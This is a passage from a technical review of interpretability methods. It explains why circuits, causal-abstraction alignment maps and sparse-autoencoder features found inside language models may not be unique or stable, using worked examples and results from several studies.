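Removing some components of a model can cause others to compensate. Wang and colleagues found *backup* heads in GPT-2 that do little until the heads they can replace are disabled. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation as the *hydra effect*. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backups because all of them are active in normal operation. But they measured each circuit's accuracy with about 96% of the edges switched off, when backups would be expected to take over, so the accuracy figures cannot rule backups out.

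Researchers could also look for prompts on which the two proposed mechanisms should give different answers. A and B both produce the correct answer on every IOI prompt, so those prompts cannot distinguish them. Prompts that include a third person or repeat the same name more often might distinguish them.

A circuit's measured accuracy depends on how researchers run it. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while *source-level* evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected outgoing edge. In the Pythia models, the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The difference reached 85 percentage points in the largest model.

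Circuits A and B each include about 70% of GPT-2's components. Source-level evaluation would restore all the outgoing edges of those components, making the two circuits much more alike and the dispute hard to see. Edge-level evaluation shows that many different selections of edges work. But we would expect low edge overlap whether the circuits are rival mechanisms or samples of one mechanism, so it doesn't favour either reading.

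### Unstable searches

Searches can return different circuits even when only one circuit is correct, because the searches are noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish this instability from non-uniqueness, much as Koopmans distinguished estimation from identification. A search can return the same circuit every time and still miss others that work equally well.

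Méloux and colleagues measured the instability of methods in the EAP family, using three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The table gives their averages. Circuit error is again the share of answers that differ from the full model's.

| What changed between searches | Overlap | Circuit error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts resampled with replacement from one dataset | 0.56 | 0.44 |
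| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Changing the settings of the search could have a larger effect. For IOI in one of the Llama models, one choice of settings gave a circuit that overlapped by only 0.07 with the typical one. But the IOI circuits in that comparison, which had 3 to 12 edges, disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are not evidence that several good circuits exist.

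Some of the instability comes from the approximations that make EAP fast. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects of edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduced this kind of error with a better way of scoring edges. The standard method, EAP-IG, shifts the input gradually from one prompt to another, then multiplies the output's average sensitivity to an activation by the activation's total change. Suppose the sensitivity is 10 in the first half of the shift and 0 in the second, while the activation stays constant in the first half and rises by 1 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 5 × 1 = 5, although the activation changed only when the output wasn't sensitive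 to it. The new method multiplies sensitivity by change at each stage and adds the results, which gives 10 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Across new samples of prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped at least about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

Better scoring did not remove the differences caused by rephrasing. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. The overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts may be consistent with this result, because Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which can hide such groups.

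### One task name, several mechanisms

Averaging over a dataset assumes that the model handles every prompt in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when this is false by mixing two tasks in equal parts, addition and recalling which object a text had placed in a particular box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means matching the full model and 0 means doing no better than with the whole circuit removed.

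| Llama circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task's prompts, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scores well on both. Of this mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. So high faithfulness cannot show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

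Even within a single task, a circuit found on one variant may not work on another. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, including IOI, by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kinds of names. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs both circuits worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. In the Qwen model, a circuit for recalling the first object in the text scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Structural overlap between circuits predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

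The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms than A and B are, because each circuit in a pair fails where the other succeeds. But the two circuits are not rival explanations of the same behaviour. Each explains prompts that the other doesn't, so dividing the task removes the conflict. Such a division may also explain why the search didn't need the three-edge core when Chen and colleagues separated the two name orders. It cannot explain A and B, because each of them handles both orders.

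A researcher may not know in advance where to divide a task. Rai and colleagues propose *data-driven circuit discovery*, which groups prompts for which the same edges seem important, then finds a circuit for each group. When the prompts came from a mixture of different tasks, each group contained prompts from only one task. The method also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other 129 pairs, the circuits it found were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts.

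## Can the same network be matched to several different algorithms?

A circuit shows which connections matter for a task, but not what they compute. To claim that a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers need to compare the two step by step. The main framework for this is *causal abstraction*, which underlies interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In the tiny XOR networks, two different algorithms achieved perfect IIA, even though each variable of an algorithm had to correspond to whole neurons. Without that restriction, far more algorithms can pass the test.

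### Matching interventions

The algorithm is a graph of variables, each computed from the variables that feed into it. The network's activations at a given layer form a list of numbers, h. An *alignment map*, φ, is an invertible function that rewrites h as a new list of the same length and assigns separate entries of that list to separate variables in the algorithm. Some entries may belong to no variable.

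To test the match, researchers choose two inputs, a base and a source, and a variable V:

1. In the algorithm, they compute V on the source, then run the base with V fixed at that value.
2. In the network, they compute φ(h) for both inputs and copy V's entries from the source's list into the base's list. They then use the inverse of φ to turn the edited list back into activations, and let the network finish its computation.
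3. They compare the two outputs.

Under the definition most researchers use, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two produce the same output for every choice of inputs and variables. Stricter definitions also cover values of the variables that no input would produce. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tests in which the outputs agree.

### One swap by hand

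A common test case is to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄) for four given items. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm computes L, whether the left pair matches, and R, whether the right pair matches, then checks whether L and R are the same.

Here is a small invented network for this task. It computes l, which is 1 if the left pair matches and −1 otherwise, and r, which does the same for the right pair. Its hidden layer contains only their sum and difference:

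h₁ = l + r, h₂ = l − r

The output is yes if |h₁| is greater than |h₂|.

| Run | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base (5, 5, 2, 7) | yes | no | 0 | 2 | no |
| Source (3, 8, 4, 4) | no | yes | 0 | −2 | no |
| Base with L from the source | no | no | −2 | 0 | yes |

In the algorithm, copying L from the source into the base makes L and R the same, so the answer becomes yes. Copying a single neuron in the network doesn't have this effect. The value of h₁ is 0 in both runs, and changing h₂ from 2 to −2 leaves the output at no. But the alignment map

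φ(h) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2)

recovers l and r. It gives (1, −1) for the base and (−1, 1) for the source. Copying the first entry gives (−1, −1), which the inverse map turns into h₁ = −2 and h₂ = 0, and the network outputs yes. Both original runs gave the answer no, so the swap did not work merely by carrying over the source's answer.

Another algorithm for the same task stores a copy of x₁ and does everything else in one step. No alignment map can match it to this hidden layer, because the layer no longer contains enough information to recover x₁. The sources (5, 5, 4, 4) and (3, 3, 4, 4) produce identical activations, but copying x₁ from the first should leave the base's answer as "no", while copying it from the second should change the answer to "yes".

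### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if a network keeps all such information, and nothing restricts φ, every algorithm for the task passes. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
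3. Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The invented network breaks the second assumption, but many real networks probably satisfy it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy it, if we ignore rounding. The fifth assumption means that the network and the algorithm already give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. A perfect match therefore depends on the network's outputs, but it provides no evidence about how the network computes them.

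The proof constructs φ as a kind of lookup table. For one variable and a list of two entries, it works like this:

1. Give every activation that can occur its own code number, and let φ write this code in both entries. If the base has code 17 and the source has code 42, their lists are (17, 17) and (42, 42). Each entry now identifies the whole input.
2. If nobody intervenes, the inverse map restores the original activations, and the network gives its usual correct answer.
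3. Copying the first entry from the source into the base gives (42, 17). No input produces this list by itself, so the inverse map can send it anywhere. The list identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. Let the inverse map send it to an activation that makes the network give that answer.
4. Each mixed list needs a different activation, because φ must be invertible. There are always enough of them. A small enough change to a suitable activation leaves the output the same, so uncountably many activations lead to each answer, but there are only countably many mixed lists.

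The full proof repeats this layer by layer, using the spare neurons to preserve information about earlier variables. The map φ performs all of the algorithm's computation, and the network only needs to be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

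### Maps that learn the task

Researchers usually look for φ with *distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced. This method keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust φ until swaps produce the algorithm's answers. It then measures IIA on new swaps. Sutter and colleagues compared three types of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, linear maps that only rotate or reflect the activations, and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks of adjustable size.

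For the equality task, they trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons to over 99% accuracy. Where the variables appeared to be located depended on the type of map. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes L and R matched well in the first two layers but much less well in the third, which could suggest that the network computes the two equalities early and then combines them. With a large non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The largest non-linear maps even reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. As training progressed, simpler maps reached a similar IIA to the larger ones.

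The algorithm that stores x₁ stayed at about 50% with every type of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. The non-linear map seems to have been too small. It could fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly, but it reached no more than 55% on a training set of 1.28 million. The network still retained x₁, since 1.28 million random inputs all gave different activations, but inputs with the same values of L and R had very similar activations, which made them hard for the map to separate. Limiting the size of a non-linear map can therefore exclude some algorithms, though here it excluded one that the network's activations could in principle support.

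The second task was indirect object identification (IOI). The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest of which learn the task. With non-linear maps, models with random weights reached 100% IIA at every size. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and these random models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the ability.

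In the largest model, accuracy began to improve only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training, while linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. This gradual change is some evidence that training makes the relevant information easier to extract, which the eight-layer map alone would not have shown.

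The maps worked on new swaps, so they had not just memorised their training examples. But IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on prompts with names that were not in the training set. A map that captured a general representation of name order should have worked on those names too.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Linear maps cannot contain the lookup table in the proof, so restricting φ to linear maps prevents the trivial matches. The restriction assumes that the network stores each variable along its own set of directions in activation space. This identifying assumption may be false. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Researchers have also found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, but this evidence is weaker. Such shapes don't necessarily conflict with linear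 encoding, which allows a variable to take up several dimensions.

A linear map may fail to match a network to an algorithm because the network does not implement the algorithm, or because it encodes the algorithm's variables non-linearly. A non-linear map can capture such an encoding, but its success may come from computation in the map rather than in the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They point out that researchers had already faced the same problem with probes, since a complex probe can learn a property that the network does not use. Proposed remedies included measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting accuracy together with complexity, but none settled the question.

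In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy. This may seem to favour linear maps, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. The linear maps' IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of a task.

### Parasite features

In a later paper, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) examine how a linear map can create a false match. They imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. They then consider an absurd algorithm in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are".

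A small numerical version shows how a swap can appear to support this algorithm. Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. Let n control the verb, which is plural if n is positive, and let n be −1 for every singular subject. Now use the invertible linear map

φ(g, n) = (g, n − g)

and assign the first entry to gender. "The man" has activations (−1, −1), which become (−1, 0), and "the woman" has (1, −1), which become (1, −2). Copying gender from the woman to the man gives (1, 0). The inverse map must keep n − g at 0, so it raises n to 1 along with g, and the verb becomes plural. Gender now appears to control the verb, although the model never uses it.

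Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It connects one direction, which separates the inputs, to an unrelated direction, which steers the output. They prove that a linear map can connect the two whenever both directions exist, the inputs cluster tightly enough along the first, and ordinary activations are far enough from the point along the second where the output changes.

Rotations need stricter conditions because they cannot amplify the difference between the groups. In the numerical example, no rotation can move n by more than 1, so n can reach the boundary at 0 but not cross it. If g were −3 and 3 instead, a rotation could raise n to 2, and the false match would succeed.

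The experiments used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, which makes them only slightly more flexible than rotations. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, such a map made gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, while rotations had a weaker effect. But in GPT-2 medium the two types of map worked about equally well, so using only rotations does not reliably avoid the problem.

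The second experiment looked at an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. When a language model adds two-digit numbers, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model does use this variable, copying its "no carry" value from the second sum to the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible map found something that behaved like it.

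Three checks suggest that this was a parasite:

- The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, where the model really does use the variable, the two directions could line up.
- Removing the two coordinates reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components might have compensated for the loss, so this check is not conclusive.
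- Maps of the same type could also make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy.

The third check is the most persuasive because no sensible method of addition changes the total by 7 when there is a carry. The map's success with a change of 10 is therefore little evidence that the model uses a carry variable. The model might still have one, perhaps in a non-linear form that these maps cannot detect.

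Parasite features are closely related to the disputed "interpretability illusions" that other researchers had described. They are a different problem from non-uniqueness, because even if only one alignment map matched an algorithm to a network, that match could be a parasite. IIA measures how the network behaves after a swap, so a researcher who uses it to describe the network's normal operation may describe that operation incorrectly.

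### Which changes to a map are harmless?

Some differences between alignment maps don't matter. For example, if a network stores a concept in three coordinates and interventions always replace all three together, rotating the coordinates among themselves should not affect the result. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out exactly which changes of this kind make no difference.

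Zaghw and colleagues study representations that divide coordinates into blocks, one for each concept. Several methods can recover each block as a whole but leave the coordinates inside it undetermined, a property called *block identifiability*. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every causal abstraction built on a given set of blocks exactly when it consists of an invertible change within each block, followed by a reordering of coordinates that have the same possible values. Researchers must also keep track of where each block has moved.

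Mixing the blocks can change what an intervention means. Suppose two concepts correspond to binary coordinates x₁ and x₂, and we replace them with

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, y₂ = x₂.

The first concept now depends on both new coordinates. Setting x₁ to 0 requires copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, so we can no longer intervene by setting one coordinate to a constant. The parasite map mixed coordinates in a similar way when it replaced n with n − g, so setting gender also changed the verb.

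The theorem identifies which changes are safe for every possible abstraction, but a change that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular one. For example, if a concept is x₁ XOR x₂, we can XOR each of x₁ and x₂ with a third coordinate, x₃, without changing the concept, because x₃ cancels out. Zaghw and colleagues also assume that the blocks already support a valid causal abstraction. Researchers can therefore use the result to decide which differences between maps to treat as a normalisation, but not to check whether they have found the right blocks. The result also doesn't guarantee anything about interventions on only part of a block.

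### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Another way to avoid choosing an alignment map is to ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without saying what it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does this with a method called Congruity. The method makes variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for the task. These changes should leave the interpretation the same. It then measures how closely a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.

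Each round makes two comparisons, one for each network, and counts a win if the network is at least as similar to its own variant as to the other network. The score is

1 − |average number of wins per round − 1|.

If the networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, which gives an average of one win per round and a score of 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, there are two wins per round and the score is 0.

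Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers they had programmed by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They compared 100 variants of each program. Scores were high between variants of the same program, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the scores also reflected that some programs were more alike than others.

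For IOI, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found similar circuits within each family and different ones across families. If a small Pythia model shares its interpretation with one many times larger, researchers could study the small one instead. However, two of the smaller Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

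The method still relies on assumptions. Its similarity measure is linear, and researchers must know enough about each network's circuit to decide which components they can safely change. Searches can return very different circuits for IOI, so the score may depend on which circuit they use. A high score also doesn't determine the algorithm, because if several algorithms fit the small network, they should fit the large one too.

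### What a restriction on the map achieves

Every restriction on φ excludes some false matches by assuming something about how networks store information.

| Permitted maps | Assumption about the network | Matches that can still mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole neurons | Each variable has its own neurons | Two different algorithms in one XOR network |
| Rotations | Each variable has its own directions, which need no rescaling | Parasites, if the groups of inputs are far enough apart |
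| Linear maps | Each variable has its own directions | Gender controlling verb number |
| Non-linear maps of limited size | A small reversible network can separate the variables | IOI in models with random weights |
| All invertible maps | None about encoding | Every algorithm for the task, under the theorem's assumptions |

A high IIA therefore supports the conclusion that, if the network stores its variables in the assumed way, it behaves under these swaps as the algorithm would. The assumption itself needs separate evidence, and a low IIA may mean only that the assumption is wrong.

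Researchers can also test whether their type of map is too flexible by trying it on a network with random weights, or on inputs unlike those used to train the map. These tests might miss a parasite, because its two directions may exist only in the trained network and work equally well on new inputs. A better test for parasites is to use the same type of map with a deliberately false algorithm that depends on the same input information, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did with the carry. If the false algorithm also gets a high IIA, a high IIA for the proposed one is weak evidence that the network uses it.

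## Are the features found inside a model unique?

A researcher who tests a network for a carry variable already knows what to look for. Often researchers have no such hypothesis and hope to learn from the activations which concepts the network represents. They usually treat each list of activations as a weighted sum of *features*, which are directions that each stand for something, such as French text or legal language, and use an algorithm to search for them. This raises the remixing problem from factor analysis, which is whether the activations determine a single set of directions.

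### Rotating two factors

Suppose two hidden factors, s₁ and s₂, produce two activations:

x₁ = 3s₁ + s₂
x₂ = s₁ + 3s₂

The factors are independent, and each has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

t₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2
t₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Each new factor has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so t₁ and t₂ have exactly the same joint distribution as s₁ and s₂. We can undo the rotation in the mixing equations:

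x₁ = √2·t₁ + 2√2·t₂
x₂ = −√2·t₁ + 2√2·t₂

Both versions give each activation a variance of 10 and the pair a covariance of 6. These numbers and the means fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so no amount of data can show whether the factors are s₁ and s₂ or t₁ and t₂. Rotating the factors by any other angle would fit the data equally well. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, also explain the problem by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of values the data supply. Here the data supply three values, two variances and a covariance, but the mixing equations have four unknown coefficients.

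If the factors are sparse, the originals can be distinguished from the rotated ones. Let each factor be zero on 90% of inputs and take varying sizes, with a random sign, on the other 10%. When only one factor is active, the activations lie on a line through the origin, so a plot of many inputs shows a cross with arms along the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3). The rotated factors are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. Both are active on the same 19% of inputs, whereas independent factors that were each active on 19% would coincide on less than 4%. The rotation also raises the average number of active factors per input from 0.2 to 0.38. A search for either independent or sparse factors would therefore select the originals.

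### Linear mixtures

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this idea to recover hidden factors, for example to separate signals that several sensors have recorded as mixtures. Its main theorem assumes that the activations are x = As, where s is the vector of factors and A is an invertible matrix, so there are as many factors as activations and no noise. If the factors are independent, have finite variance and include at most one Gaussian, then the distribution of x determines A up to the order, sign and scale of its columns, which can be fixed by convention.

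Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for factors with smooth distributions. After rescaling, only a rotation remains unknown. If two sets of independent factors both fit, the logarithm of the probability density is a sum of one-variable functions in either set of coordinates, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal in both. When the factors are non-Gaussian, the diagonal entries all differ at some point, so the matrix there is diagonal along only one set of perpendicular axes. The entries are equal everywhere for Gaussian factors, and the matrix stays diagonal after any rotation.

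### Non-linear mixtures

The guarantee no longer holds if the activations can be any smooth, invertible function of the factors. Georges Darmois found a counterexample in 1952, which Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised in 1999. It works for any two quantities, such as people's height and weight. We can keep height and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. That percentile is equally likely to take any value at every height, so it is independent of height. We could also keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight, or start with some blend of height and weight. In each case, the two resulting quantities are independent and together retain all the original information. Assuming non-Gaussian factors doesn't help, because we can rescale each new factor to have whatever distribution we want.

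*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a related result about algorithms that try to give each factor its own coordinate. Any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be invertibly scrambled in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged. An algorithm given only the data cannot distinguish the scrambled factors from the originals unless its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

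They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

### Evidence that restores uniqueness

One remedy is to observe another variable that changes the factors' distribution. Suppose the Gaussian factors s₁ and s₂ have variances 4 and 1 in news articles, and 1 and 4 in fiction. The covariance of t₁ and t₂ is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in news and −1.5 in fiction. It averages zero over equal amounts of both, but a researcher who knows which texts are news can see that t₁ and t₂ are dependent within each group.

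Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that such an extra observation, for example a class label or a position in time, can be enough to identify the factors even when the mixing is non-linear. The factors must be independent given that observation, their distributions must come from a certain broad family and change enough with the observation, and no two settings of the factors may produce the same data. The data then determine the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each one, unless only the averages of the factors change, in which case some linear mixing can remain.

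Interventions on the factors can also help identify them, even when the factors influence one another. A *perfect* intervention cuts one factor off from its usual causes. According to the review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), one perfect intervention on each factor determines which factors affect which when the mixing is linear. One theorem for non-linear mixing requires two per factor, but *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that one each can suffice for two factors, even if nobody knows which intervention targeted which factor. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* that unlabelled interventions on single factors are enough to identify Gaussian factors, which ICA cannot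 separate.

A third kind of evidence comes from pairs of inputs that share some concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three concepts and share two. Their method subtracts one text's activations from the other's, then explains the difference with as few concept changes as possible, without needing labels for which concepts changed.

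Their theorem has two steps. First, if activations are a linear function of concepts and the pairs vary enough, accurate reconstruction determines the concept changes up to an invertible linear mixture. Second, requiring sparsity leaves only their order and scale undetermined, because any other mixing increases the average number of changes, much as the rotation raised 0.2 to 0.38.

### Which assumptions could we check?

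Researchers have a language model's activations but not its true factors, so they can check some of these assumptions only indirectly.

| Evidence | Main assumptions | Possible check in a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations alone (linear ICA) | Independent, non-Gaussian factors, no more numerous than the activations | Are the recovered factors independent and non-Gaussian? |
| An observed label, such as topic | Factors are independent within each topic and vary differently across topics | Are the recovered factors independent within each topic? |
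| Interventions | Each factor changes by itself at least once | Did an edit to the text change only the intended concept? |
| Pairs of texts | Linear encoding, and no two concepts that always change together | For pairs the researcher wrote, which concepts change together? |

The factors underlying language are probably not independent, since legal terms and formal phrasing, for example, often occur together. It is hard to verify that an intervention changes only one factor, because an edit that changes one concept for a human reader may change several for the network. Intervening on activations directly doesn't avoid this problem, because a researcher would have to know a factor's direction to change that factor alone.

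The theorem about pairs allows concepts to be correlated, but it has other demanding assumptions. The concepts that vary must have linearly independent directions, so there can be no more of them than activations. The number of concepts that vary across random pairs of Wikipedia sentences could easily exceed that limit. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, which rules out a concept that the network stores at exactly two values, such as singular and plural. The researcher must also know how many concepts vary. Joshi and colleagues did not know this number for real text, and their experiments used as many learned directions as activations.

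They compared the method with ordinary sparse autoencoders, described below, on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. The scores measure how well the learned directions correlate with labelled concepts, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Test data | Paired method | Best ordinary autoencoder | Probe trained on labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words differing in language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
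| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method has a large advantage for correlated concepts in simple word lists, the case it was designed for. Its advantage is small on the more realistic datasets in the last three rows, and for sycophancy and refusal it performs much worse than a probe trained on the labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder chooses features

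Most searches for features in language models use neither pairs nor labels. They use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns a long list of features, called a dictionary, from the activations alone. Its encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

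‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

The dictionary is usually many times longer than the list of activations, because researchers suspect that networks store more features than they have dimensions, an idea called *superposition*. The basic ICA theorem doesn't cover this case, so it doesn't guarantee that two SAEs will find the same features.

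### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether features are unique by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.) In Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 features were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

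The threshold is fairly low, since two directions 45 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.707 and would just pass. Even with nine SAEs trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly well where the feature was active. The most similar feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and a vague description. A researcher with only that other SAE would probably never have learned of the Supreme Court feature.

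Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, while longer training raised it. Standard SAEs, which penalise large feature strengths, shared more features than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this difference in GPT-2 by estimating, for each feature, the probability that a new run would contain one with a similar decoder direction. They called a feature *stable* if this probability was at least 95% and *unstable* if it was at most 5%.

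| SAE type | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several values of k at once | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

The standard SAE is by far the most reproducible but also the least accurate. Researchers commonly choose an SAE for its accuracy, and can therefore end up with one whose features depend more on the random seed.

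Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment can improve). Different starting weights lead to different optima, so seed dependence alone doesn't prove non-identifiability. There could be a single best dictionary that training fails to find. More data doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for a TopK SAE from 10 million to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

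### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Unstable features matter less to the model than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and deleted features from the reconstructions. Unstable features are active less than half as often, so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. Even so, deleting the stable features damaged both the reconstructions and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more.

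Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. They mentioned phrases 4% of the time for unstable features and 32% for stable ones.

Individual unstable features rarely recur across runs, but the space they span does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions among one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. As in the rotation problem, but on a larger scale, the activations determine the subspace but not the features within it.

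To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the runs found similar subspaces.

The result for GPT-2 is less clear than in this example. Its unstable features span the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones, so the subspace they share takes up much of the whole space. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that ambiguity within a subspace may not explain every unstable feature.

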